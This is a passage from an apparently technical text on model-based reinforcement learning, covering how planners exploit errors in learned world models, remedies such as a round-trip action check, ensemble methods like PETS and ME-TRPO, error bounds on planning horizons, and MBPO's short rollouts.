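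The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about Wall. Jia and colleagues attribute 19 of 25 failures there to the search, because a scripted path through the door had a lower predicted cost than anything in CEM's last batch. But a model can wrongly predict that a failing plan reaches the goal and still rate a correct plan better, so the same failure can involve both a model error and a search that missed the better plan. A longer search would not necessarily find that plan. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tripling the number of candidates on Wall raised success from 0.39 to only 0.45, which is not a significant gain, and doubling the number of iterations lowered it. A better starting point did help in Jia and colleagues' experiments, where CEM solved 59 of 64 Wall problems instead of 39 when its first batch included action sequences from recorded demonstrations.

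### Two obvious remedies that fall short

Some adversarial plans use actions larger than any in the training data. Capping the actions lowers the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of the planned actions are out of range, and capping leaves the rate at 16%. The model's errors there come from combinations of individually ordinary actions. Capping also lowers success somewhat on Cube and TwoRoom, as the table further down shows.

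A planner could also discard plans whose predicted future looks unlike the training data. The researchers tested such novelty scores on problems that CEM had already solved, checking whether a score could separate later plans that still worked from those that had turned adversarial. They measured the probability that a score rates a failing plan as more suspicious than a working one, so guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores got 0.56 and 0.63.

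These scores fail because they inspect predictions the planner has already optimized. The planner searches for a predicted future that ends at the goal image, which looks like ordinary data. All but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, had predicted end states as close to the training data as real frames are. The denoising penalty of Boney and colleagues instead examines the actions together with the states, and it acts during the search rather than afterwards.

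### Reading the actions back from the prediction

A plan, unlike an image, includes actions, which should match the movement that the model predicts. In the round-trip check from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, a small inverse model trained on real data infers actions from the predicted states of each candidate plan. The planner adds a penalty wherever the inferred actions differ from the planned ones.

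The models predict only one state per block of five actions, which makes single actions hard to check. Suppose an agent moves along a line. The blocks (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) both move it three units, so a network given only the start and end states can do no better than predict the average, 0.6, for every action. A check of single actions would then give each of these valid blocks a squared error of 1.2. The network can recover the sum of the block, which is 3 in both cases. If a plan's actions sum to 6 but the predicted states show a movement of three units, the squared error of the sum is 9. On TwoRoom, a network explained 96% of the variation in the sums but predicted single actions no better than their mean.

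The check therefore compares sums, so the penalty only has to be larger for the adversarial plan than for the working one, by enough to cancel the model's error in favor of the adversarial plan. It does not have to identify adversarial plans reliably, which no score did. The network trains in minutes and adds 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time.

| Success of a single plan | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
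| CEM after 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM with capped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CEM stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM with a check of single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The "best iteration" row favors CEM because the stopping point is chosen with hindsight. On Wall, the check also beat a penalty based on disagreement among five models, which reached 0.61. The check lowered the adversarial rate there from 52% to 10%. Its largest gain was with MPPI and JEPA-WM on Wall, where success rose from 0.56 to 0.94.

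The researchers also measured what share of the predicted cost difference between two candidates showed up in their true costs. On Wall, plain CEM's share was 85% at iteration 10 but only 44% at iteration 20, so by then more than half of what CEM selected for was model error. With the check, the share at iteration 20 was still 80%.

The check is not worth adding everywhere. None of the six planners with low adversarial rates gained significantly from it, and JEPA-WM's success rate on PushT fell from 0.67 to 0.52. The check also suits tasks in which actions add up, whereas the actions in Reacher are torques on the joints of an arm. It raised success there only from 0.37 to 0.41, despite an adversarial rate of 47%.

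Predictions can be consistent with the actions and still be wrong. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found models whose predicted transitions made the actions very easy to infer, but by a rule that failed on real transitions. The round-trip check avoids learning such a rule by training the inverse model on real data. But it would probably miss the error when the robot drives straight at a wall. The model predicts that "forward" moves the robot forward, and the inverse model infers "forward" from that prediction, so the check passes.

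### The faulty labels behind the Wall results

The exploits on Wall came from a mistake in the training data, which store both camera frames and the agent's position. In the frames, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it predicts only half the change in position that an action causes, and the adversarial plans contained oversized actions that exploited this error. Its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contain the same mistake.

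Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised CEM's success from 0.39 to 0.82 and cut the adversarial rate to 5%. Fine-tuning on the original labels hardly helped (0.42 on 50 problems), so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

This somewhat weakens the study's main finding. Four of the seven high adversarial rates come from Wall, including the two highest. Without that task, three of nine combinations have a high rate, one on Reacher and two on Cube. But faulty data are common in practice, and the round-trip check reached 0.76 on Wall without anyone having to find the fault first.

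### Using the model to judge plans

Another way to limit exploitation is to use the model only to choose among plans that something else proposes. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from H-JEPA, a planner that sets subgoals at its upper levels and chooses actions at the lowest. H-JEPA improves its plans with up to 90 gradient steps per level. On AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, the researchers measured how far the executed actions ended from the current subgoal. This error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 gradient steps and to 22.8 after 30, then rose to 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling.

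They then collected eight candidate plans from each of three sources at 300 saved states and executed all of them:

| Source of the plans | Correlation of predicted and true ranking | Average underestimate of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 17.4 |
| Recorded data | 0.41 | 1.9 |
| Network that proposes plans for a goal | 0.28 | 1.2 |

The same model could rank recorded or proposed plans moderately well, but it was no better than chance at ranking plans that gradient search had produced using it. The predicted cost of a plan is its true cost minus some amount of optimism. If the optimism is the same for every candidate, it cancels out when the planner compares them. But a gradient step follows the slope of the predicted cost, so it lowers that cost partly by lowering the true cost and partly by raising the optimism.

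CriticJEPA trains a network to propose plans, using only recorded trajectories and the states they reached. It then uses the unchanged world model to pick the proposal with the lowest predicted cost. On AntMaze, H-JEPA succeeded in 67.6% of episodes, compared with 44.7% for a single proposal and 78.7% for the lowest-cost proposal from a pool. Taking five gradient steps on each proposal, with a penalty for moving away from it, raised the success rate to 89.1% with 26 times less computation than H-JEPA. More steps did not help. In a separate test on one model, success was 84.0% with no gradient steps, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty.

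The approach depends on good proposals. On Cube, a single proposal already solved every problem, so the world model couldn't improve the result, and on one version of the task the five gradient steps lowered success to 92%. The approach also depends on the model ranking plans reasonably well, which it doesn't always do. On Metaworld, Jia and colleagues used the model to choose among 30 recorded action sequences that suited each new task. Its choice succeeded on 50% of tasks with DINO-WM and 52% with JEPA-WM, compared with 45% for a random choice. Averaging the 30 sequences without using the model solved 76%.

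### Does replanning solve the problem?

Real agents usually replan from fresh observations, so a bad plan may do little harm. The Wall results seem to support this. With replanning, plain CEM reaches 0.88 on its second plan, nearly the same as the 0.89 with the round-trip check.

The published Wall benchmark stops each search after 10 iterations, just before success starts to decline, so its score is weak evidence about longer searches. The first plan already solved 66% of the problems with the check and 54% without it. On Cube, where a second plan has to start from wherever the first one left the cube, replanning raised plain CEM's success rate only from 64% to 70%, and adding the check raised it to 81%.

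Replanning can even make exploitation worse. Boney and colleagues point out that each new search usually starts from the previous solution, so the optimizer in effect spends more iterations on every action. H-JEPA also replans throughout an episode, and Liu and colleagues measured errors in its individual replanning windows.

Replanning can also do poorly for reasons other than exploitation. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested planners that looked five steps ahead. On distant goals, replanning raised success only from 23% to 30%. When the planners used the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps away to twenty. With the learned model, success at twenty steps was 40%, so model error explains almost none of those failures. Five steps was too short a search to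 show which actions led towards the target.

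## Ensembles of models: PETS and ME-TRPO

A planner that searches one learned model for long enough tends to find that model's mistakes. Two methods published by Berkeley's AI research lab in 2018 were designed to make this harder by training an ensemble of several models and looking for plans that do well across all of them. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) searches over action sequences, while ME-TRPO (model-ensemble trust-region policy optimization) trains a policy on simulated data.

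### Noise and ignorance

People block the wheeled robot on 20% of its trips through corridor A. Even with this exact figure, the robot could not predict whether the next trip would be clear. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment, and more data does not reduce it. The outcome of driving at the wall is not random, but the model has almost no data from there. The resulting uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and a few collisions would remove it.

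Noise and ignorance often occur together. After ten trips through corridor A, the robot has only a rough estimate of how often people block it. A thousand trips would make the estimate precise, but the next trip would be as unpredictable as before. A planner can account for noise of a known size when it computes the expected return. Ignorance is more dangerous because the model can overestimate a plan's return where it has no data to correct the error.

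### Why several models are harder to exploit than one

Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of predicting that the robot can drive through the wall. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five make this mistake is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

In practice, a planner has to combine the five predicted returns into one score. Take a robot that earns reward for the distance it runs, and five plans it might choose:

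| Plan | Predictions of the five models | Mean | Minimum | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady run | 10, 11, 9, 10, 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Lunge, one model too optimistic | 2, 1, 3, 2, 22 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Lunge, one model wildly optimistic | 2, 1, 3, 2, 92 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| New gait | 15, 14, 13, 16, 8 | 13.2 | 8 | 14 |
| Stunt that all five overrate | 20, 19, 21, 20, 18 | 19.6 | 18 | 3 |

With the mean, the lunge scores higher than the steady run once the fifth model predicts more than 42. The minimum rejects the lunge however large that prediction gets. But one model's prediction for the new gait is too low, so the minimum also rejects that gait, even though it is actually better than the steady run. Neither rule helps with the stunt.

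Averaging also reduces ordinary errors, to the extent that the models' errors are independent. In the earlier calculation without the rare flaw, the plan with the highest predicted value out of a thousand had a predicted value of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. Averaging five models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a fifth, so the chosen plan has a predicted value of 3.5 and a true value of 3.0. But if half of the error variance is common to all the models, the true value reaches only 2.6, and adding more models cannot raise it above 2.65.

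### PETS, step by step

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) start with one trial of random actions and train five networks on the recorded transitions. Each network gets its own bootstrap sample of N transitions, drawn at random with replacement from the N recorded. Some transitions appear several times in a sample and about 37% do not appear at all, so the training data differs slightly between networks.

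Each network is probabilistic, meaning that it outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next value of every state variable. For a single variable, training minimizes

Σ (μ − s′)²/σ² + log σ²

over the transitions. A large σ² makes errors cheaper but raises the second term, so the network does best when σ² equals its typical squared error. The variance thus represents noise in the environment, while differences between the five networks represent ignorance.

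This training does not control the variance for states missing from the data. Chua and colleagues noticed that the variance sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded towards infinity there, so they kept it between the lowest and highest values that occurred on the training data.

To score an action sequence, PETS makes 20 copies of the current state, called particles. It assigns each particle one of the five networks and draws the particle's next state from that network's predicted distribution. It repeats this up to the horizon, and the sequence's score is the total reward averaged over the particles. CEM uses these scores to search for the best sequence. The robot executes the first action and plans again, and after each trial the algorithm retrains the networks on all the data so far.

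Trajectory sampling has two versions. In TS1, each particle gets a new random network at every step, while in TS∞ it keeps the same one throughout. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, a 2026 paper, writes out the objectives for both and shows that they generally differ. Suppose five networks predict that a robot covers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 units per step on an unfamiliar floor. After 100 steps, the TS∞ particles end up between 80 and 120 units away, which fairly reflects the robot's uncertainty about the floor. In TS1, the differences mostly cancel, and the particles end up about 100 units away, with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

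TS1 has an advantage when only one network contains a flaw. If the robot needs three steps to get through the wall and only one of five networks allows it, a fifth of the particles get through in TS∞, but only one in 125 in TS1.

PETS protects against model exploitation by averaging across the networks, as in the "mean" column of the table. It does not lower the score when the networks disagree, so a single wildly optimistic network could still determine which plan it chooses.

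### What PETS achieved, and which parts mattered

Chua and colleagues tested PETS on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a robot arm, pushing with a robot arm, and making the Half-cheetah run. On Half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), two leading model-free methods of the time. On all four tasks, it reached PPO's final level in fewer than 100 trials. A method based on Gaussian processes, an older type of model with built-in uncertainty estimates, did slightly better on the pole task but was too slow to run on the others.

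The learning curves show the highest reward so far in each experiment, averaged over ten experiments, so they can never fall. If the planner had found a flaw in the model after a good trial and started doing worse, the curves would not show it.

The researchers also compared four kinds of model:

| Model | Represents noise | Represents ignorance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of probabilistic networks | yes | yes | 1 |
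| Single probabilistic network | yes | no | 2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | no | yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | no | no | 4 |

The probabilistic ensemble performed best on every task except cartpole. The choice of model mattered much more than the method for propagating particles through it. Chua and colleagues conclude that modelling both kinds of uncertainty is crucial. But a single probabilistic network did better than an ensemble of deterministic ones. This is odd if ensembles work mainly by using differences between their networks' predictions to show what the model hasn't learned, since a single network has no other predictions to compare.

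This may be partly because random particles spread out over time. Once they are far apart, every action sequence gets a similar expected reward for the distant steps, so the steps that the model can't predict have little effect on the planner's choice. A deterministic network gives a single prediction for each step, with no indication of uncertainty, however distant the step is.

### ME-TRPO: improvement in most of the models

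In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) use an ensemble of models to train a policy. They first trained a policy with a single model on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. By the end of each round of policy training, the policy's predicted performance had risen but its real performance had dropped. The usual safeguards against overfitting, such as testing on held-out data, do not prevent this because the policy moves towards states that the data do not cover.

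ME-TRPO trains several deterministic networks on the same data, without bootstrapping. They differ only in their initial weights and in the order in which they receive the data. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. Simulate episodes with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network to predict each step.
2. Improve the policy on these episodes with TRPO, a model-free method that limits how far the policy can change in one update.
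3. After every five updates, estimate the policy's return in each network separately. Continue as long as the policy has improved in more than 70% of them. If it hasn't, allow a limited number of further updates in case it recovers, and then stop.
4. Run the policy in the real environment for 3,000 steps (6,000 for the humanoid robot), add the data and retrain the networks.

With five networks, the policy has to improve in at least four. This rule counts networks and ignores the size of the improvement, so it avoids both mistakes in the table of plans. Switching from the steady run to the lunge is an improvement in only one model, so the rule rejects it even if that model predicts 92. The new gait is an improvement in four, so the rule accepts it although the minimum would not, but the rule also still accepts the stunt.

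On six simulated locomotion tasks, ME-TRPO matched the performance of model-free methods with about 100 times less data. Results kept improving as the ensemble grew from one network to 5, 10 and 20, especially on Half-cheetah and Ant, where the dynamics are more complex. However, the method required a lot of computation. On one graphics processor, a run took about 10 hours for Swimmer and 110 hours for Ant, with most of the time spent training the networks.

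Kurutach and colleagues also tried other ways of combining five networks. Using the mean or the median of the predicted next states did not prevent overfitting, and on Half-cheetah the policy got worse later in training. The mean of five predictions is a deterministic model, so the policy can adapt to its flaws as it would to a single network's. Keeping one network for a whole episode also left some room for overfitting. Choosing a new network at every step was the most robust method across tasks, consistent with the one-in-125 example above.

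In another test, the researchers stopped each round according to the policy's real performance, which a practitioner would not normally know. Surprisingly, the results were worse than with the 70% rule. They attribute this to excessive caution, which made the policy explore too little and left the networks with poorer data to learn from.

### Do the models disagree where they are wrong?

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures disagreement between M models as

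u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖f_m(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

where f_m is the prediction of model m and μ is the mean prediction. If five models predict that the robot will be at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, then u = 2. If all five predict that it will be at position 3, on the far side of the wall, then u = 0, although they are all wrong.

The second case is quite plausible because the models have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings, so each is likely to make the same mistake at the wall, whatever its initial weights. Bootstrapping doesn't help much either, because resampling the recordings adds no new collisions. It also can't reveal faulty labels like those in the Wall benchmark, because every sample contains the same mistake. Correcting those labels helped much more than penalizing disagreement among five models.

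Several studies from 2026 compare ensemble disagreement with actual prediction error. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the published ensemble of RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Disagreement ranked predictions by error very well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps (1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation). But the disagreement was far too small. If it matched the size of the errors, about 68% of them would be within one standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions, but only 4.6% were at 100 steps.

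Singh traces this to how the ensemble is built. Its five members share most of one network, so they can differ only in their final layers. The published code also gives every member the mean prediction as its next input, which stops their differences from accumulating as the errors do. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The gap between disagreement and error widens with the length of the rollout, so a planner that subtracts disagreement from the reward cannot fully correct for it by multiplying the penalty by a constant.

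The same code also shows how easily an ensemble can stop estimating noise. Its training loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution, which on average equals (μ − s′)² + σ². Training can always reduce this loss by shrinking σ to zero, even in a noisy environment, whereas the PETS loss penalizes a variance that is too small. Singh tested one robot, one gait and one dataset, and trained no policy, so the practical effect of these errors is unknown.

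Even the ranking of errors by disagreement can fail away from the training data. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared five versions of PreJEPA, an image-based model, on a simulated cheetah. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 in situations typical of a policy trained for the task, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, in situations from random behaviour. Disagreement stopped predicting PreJEPA's error outside familiar behaviour, where a planner most needs the warning. In a wider mix of situations, the correlation was 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel, two other kinds of model.

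Vakalis tried to improve the signal by combining disagreement, with equal weight, with a measure of distance from the training data. This helped slightly with PreJEPA, but it lowered the correlation from 0.78 to 0.76 for TD-MPC2 and from 0.42 to 0.39 for LeWorldModel.

In long rollouts, disagreement can even fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of model used in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images and train their policies on experience generated by the model. The model runs forward in a compressed internal state. The researchers trained five extra networks to predict the next internal state and measured how much the predictions differed. They ran 50-step rollouts of the model on four simulated tasks and executed the same actions in the real simulator.

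When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the predicted body positions drifted further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues think that the model pulls its rollouts back towards internal states that were common in training, where the networks agree. They acknowledge that their visual evidence for this is qualitative. The model also systematically overestimated rewards, possibly because the familiar states came from successful behaviour.

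For comparison, they looked at a PETS-style ensemble that predicts joint positions and speeds directly. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, but its disagreement stayed high, so the failure was at least detectable. Most of the evidence that disagreement works as a warning signal comes from models of this kind, and it does not automatically apply to models that work from images.

Better predictions don't guarantee safer plans either. In a navigation task from *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble had an average ten-step prediction error of 0.90, compared with 1.18 for a residual model. Yet the agent collided in 38% of episodes with the ensemble and in 18% with the residual model. These results come from a single environment, but they were similar in all four training runs.

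### Can a single model do as well?

Probabilistic ensembles remain popular, and *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) calls them a particularly successful architecture. If disagreement is such an uneven guide to error, their success may have another cause. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) investigated this using MBPO, a Dyna-style method that trains a policy and a value function on short simulated rollouts. On the Humanoid task, MBPO did much better with seven probabilistic networks than with one deterministic network, although the two had similar prediction errors. The paper attributed the gap to the value function, because the same errors in the predicted state caused much larger errors in value when the agent had trained with a single network.

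The paper explains this with the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a function can change. If the value function has a Lipschitz constant of 10, a predicted state that is off by 0.1 changes the value by at most 1. With a constant of 1,000, the same error could change the value by up to 100, and a planner would find the states where this happens. The models in an ensemble predict slightly different next states, so the value function learns from a range of nearby states and becomes smoother. This explanation would also fit the good performance of the single probabilistic network in PETS, whose random samples vary in a similar way, although PETS has no value function to smooth.

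To test the explanation, the researchers kept a single deterministic network and smoothed the value function directly. For each state during training, they looked for a small change to the state that would alter the value most, and penalized the resulting change in value. On five simulated locomotion tasks, this version matched or beat MBPO with an ensemble, averaged over eight runs. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final performance with about 60% of the real steps. Computing time fell from 60 hours to 45 on Walker and from 62 to 48 on Ant.

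Two variants did worse. Changing the state at random, instead of in the most harmful way, helped only a little on Walker. Limiting the slope of the value function everywhere barely helped on the three harder tasks, apparently because the function could no longer represent real differences in value. The slope matters mainly near states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

This is good evidence that much of the ensemble's benefit in MBPO comes from smoothing the value function. However, the evidence covers only a method that learns a value function in simulators with dense, smooth rewards. A smooth value function would not stop a robot from driving at a wall if the model consistently predicted that it would get through. A single network also provides no disagreement signal, as the paper acknowledges, so methods that penalize disagreement would need another source of uncertainty.

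Dropout switches off a random part of a network for each prediction, so that one network gives varied answers. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combines dropout with the trajectory sampling of PETS. On the Walker2d task, this method's average return was 20% higher than MBPO's and nearly four times that of PETS. Deep PILCO, an older method, also relies on dropout but failed on every task in the same comparison except balancing a pendulum, so dropout alone does not explain the gain.

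*Dream-MPC*, the gradient-based planner from earlier, keeps one dynamics model but trains several value functions, and lowers a plan's score where they disagree about the predicted states. This avoids the computation needed for several dynamics models, but every value function evaluates the same predicted state. If the model wrongly puts the robot on the far side of the wall, next to the dock, the value functions may all give that state a similarly high value, so the plan would receive little penalty.

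## How model error limits the planning horizon, and the case for short rollouts

Models trained on the same data can share a mistake, so some model error always reaches the planner. The harm depends on how far ahead the planner looks, so many methods use a learned model for only a few steps at a time.

### Why the harm can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays on a table and 0 after it falls off. It has two gaits, one safe and one with a 1% chance of a fall at each step. The learned model swaps their risks, so the planner chooses the risky gait.

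With a discount of 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 steps and the safe gait has a return of 10. The Bellman equation for the risky gait is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × V, which gives 9.17, so the mix-up lowers the return by 0.83. With a discount of 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. The safe gait has a return of 100 and the risky one 50.3, so the same mix-up roughly halves the return. Making the horizon ten times as long therefore makes the loss about sixty times as large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses an abstract version of this example.

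In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a general limit on such errors, the simulation lemma. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let d be the model's largest error, measured as before by the share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states. Researchers call this share the total variation distance. Then, for every policy,

|predicted return − true return| ≤ d·h·(h − 1)

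At each step, the simulated run departs from the real one with probability at most d, so after t steps it has departed with probability at most t·d. Once it has departed, its reward at each step is off by at most 1. The reward at step t is weighted by gᵗ, so the total error is at most d·(g + 2g² + 3g³ + …), which equals d·h·(h − 1). This bound grows roughly as h² because the agent adds up rewards over about h steps, and a typical one of those steps comes after about h earlier steps at which the run could have departed.

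For the robot on the table, the limit is 0.9 at a horizon of 10, close to the true loss of 0.83. At a horizon of 100 it is 99, about twice the true loss, because t·d grows past 1, which a probability cannot exceed. In 2024, Lobel and Parr derived a tighter limit, h − h/(1 + (h − 1)·d), which equals the loss in the table example exactly.

### How far ahead is safe?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tighter limit to say when serious reversals are impossible. It counts a reversal only if one policy is better by more than e in reality and the other is better by more than e in the model. For that to happen, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2e. If the model misjudges every policy by at most e, no such reversal exists. Setting the limit equal to e and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

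H = [(1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)] / 2

As long as the effective horizon is no longer than H, the model cannot reverse any two policies by more than e.

| Largest model error d | Safe horizon for e = 0.1 | Safe horizon for e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 |

For e = 1, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 extends the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lengthens the horizon only about tenfold, because the horizon grows roughly with the inverse square root of the error. If the error stays the same, raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the largest possible reversal from roughly 100d to roughly 10,000d.

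The formula is hard to apply to a real robot because d is a worst case. If a model gives probability 1 to the wheeled robot driving through the wall, then d = 1, however accurate the model is everywhere else, and the safe horizon for e = 1 is two steps. Harmless errors can have the same effect. If the robot ends up 2 metres along a corridor and the model predicts 2.001 metres with certainty, the two predictions share no probability, so d is 1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) makes this point and measures the error as an average distance instead.

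The formula also gives only an upper limit. For the two misleading models in the earlier three-state example, it allows reversals of up to 8.8 and 8.5, but the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. The limit was far too high for the first model and did not show that the second was more dangerous.

In practice, it means that an agent with a poor model should plan less far ahead. Nan Jiang and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2015 for agents with little data. Sampling errors typically shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Under the formula, a tenfold longer horizon requires a hundredfold smaller error, which would take about 10,000 times as much data.

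Shortening the horizon can lead to worse decisions even when the model is perfect. For example, a robot might be able to reach a dock worth 1 on its second step and another worth 3 on its tenth. With a discount of 0.9, the near dock has a discounted value of 0.9 and the far one 3 × 0.9⁹, or 1.16, so the robot chooses the far dock. Lowering the discount to 0.8 shortens the effective horizon and reduces these values to 0.8 and 0.40, so the robot chooses the near dock. Fan and Ramadge call the conflict between accumulated model error and shortsighted decisions the planning horizon dilemma.

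### MBPO: short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), a Dyna-style method that tries to escape the dilemma by separating the task horizon from the length of model rollouts. The agent still optimizes for rewards far in the future, but each model rollout lasts only a few steps. Earlier methods such as ME-TRPO simulated episodes from the starting state, so long tasks required long rollouts, and some researchers had shortened the benchmark tasks to keep rollouts short.

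MBPO starts its rollouts from states that the agent has really visited. The original version repeats these steps:

1. Train an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on all the real data so far.
2. Take one step in the real environment with the current policy and store the transition.
3. Pick 400 stored states at random. From each, simulate k steps with the current policy, using a randomly chosen network for each step.
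4. Update the policy and its value function 20 to 40 times on the simulated transitions, using Soft Actor-Critic.
5. After 1,000 real steps, go back to step 1.

Soft Actor-Critic learns from single transitions, so a rollout does not have to reach the end of the task. The value function estimates the return after the rollout stops. In a 1,000-step robot running task, a rollout can start from a state at step 700, and the model never has to predict the 700 steps before it. Sutton's original Dyna, which simulates single steps, is the special case of rollout length k = 1.

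### When a simulated step is worth taking

Janner and colleagues first looked for a guarantee that the true return is at least the predicted return minus some amount C. Any policy change that raises the predicted return by more than C must then improve the true return.

C depends on two errors. One is the model's error m, averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits. The other, p, is the largest difference, in any state, between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the behaviour policy. For rollouts that run the full length of the task, with rewards of at most 1,

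C = 2·[g·h²·(m + 2p) + 2h·p]

With a discount of 0.99 and both errors at 0.01, C is 598. No policy can have a return above 100, so the guarantee never applies.

For rollouts of k steps from real states, their bound simplifies to

C = 2·[h²·gᵏ·p + 2h·p + h·k·(m + 2p)]

The term h²·gᵏ·p accounts for rollouts starting from states that older policies visited, which the new policy may not reach. It shrinks as k grows, since the new policy then controls more of the run. The term 2h·p does not depend on k. The last term is the model's error, which builds up with every simulated step. This term includes 2p because the model may be less accurate in the states the new policy reaches.

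The first simulated step reduces the starting-state term by h·p and increases the model term by h·(m + 2p), so the sum of the two terms grows even if m is zero. Each later step reduces the starting-state term by less than the one before. Taken literally, the bound implies that the best rollout length is k = 0, which means not using the model at all.

Janner and colleagues thought the allowance of 2p was too pessimistic, so they measured how quickly a model's error grows as the policy changes. They trained a model on data from one policy, continued to improve the policy without retraining the model, and recorded the model's error on each new policy. The error rose as the policy moved away from the one that produced the data. But it rose more slowly when the model had more training data, so the extra data also helped the model generalize to new policies.

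If m′ is the model's error under the new policy, the bound becomes

C = 2·[h²·gᵏ·p + h·k·m′]

Let p be the policy shift, m′ the model's error under the new policy, g the discount, and h = 1/(1 − g). The first model step removes h·p from the error bound and adds h·m′, so it lowers the bound whenever m′ is smaller than p. After k steps, another step helps as long as gᵏ is larger than m′/p. With a discount of 0.99, the best rollout length is 11 steps if m′ is 90% of p, and 69 steps if it is half of p. Rollouts are therefore justified only when the model copes well with new policies.

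This result is a reason to use a model, but it doesn't show how to choose k. Janner and colleagues say that it does not by itself suggest an algorithm, and they used rollouts shorter than 69 steps. Fan and Ramadge's objection is more basic. The bound measures error by total variation, but the simulated robots in the experiments move deterministically, so any imperfect model of them has an error of 1. They also find it implausible that the bound favours long rollouts when the model is nearly perfect, since errors only accumulate with length.

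Their analysis covers deterministic systems and still supports short rollouts, which reduce the model-error term from roughly h², where h is the horizon, to roughly h times the branch length. With a horizon of 100 and branches of about ten steps, that is a tenfold reduction. Short branches also keep the total error bounded. If each step of the dynamics magnifies an existing error by 5%, then with a discount of 0.99 the discounted error still grows by about 4% per step, and the total has no limit. With a discount of 0.9 inside the branch, the discounted error shrinks by 5.5% per step, and the total stays below about 18 times the original error.

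Fan and Ramadge's error bound is lowest for branches of length zero, but they do not recommend those. In typical simulated running tasks, the reward is the robot's speed minus a penalty for effort, so an agent that looked only at the current state would avoid the penalty by doing nothing. Longer branches let the policy improve more, while shorter ones make the predicted improvement more reliable. Neither paper gives a formula for balancing the two.

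### What MBPO achieved

Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with five other methods on simulated robots, using the full 1,000-step tasks and five runs each. MBPO learned much faster than the model-free methods and eventually performed about as well as the best of them. On Ant, a four-legged robot, it needed 300,000 real steps to reach the level that Soft Actor-Critic reached after 3 million. It learned from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and 40 minutes on Walker2d, a two-legged one. PETS, which plans with a similar ensemble but has no policy, had trouble with Ant.

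Some of this speed could have come from the large number of updates per real step, so the researchers gave Soft Actor-Critic the same number of updates without simulated data. It learned slightly faster than before but did not come close to MBPO.

They then varied the rollout length on Hopper:

| Rollout length | Result on Hopper |
|---|---|
| 1 step, rising to 15 during training | best |
| 1 step throughout | kept much of the benefit |
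| 200 steps | model still fairly accurate, but learning was worse than with shorter rollouts |
| 500 steps | model too inaccurate for effective learning |

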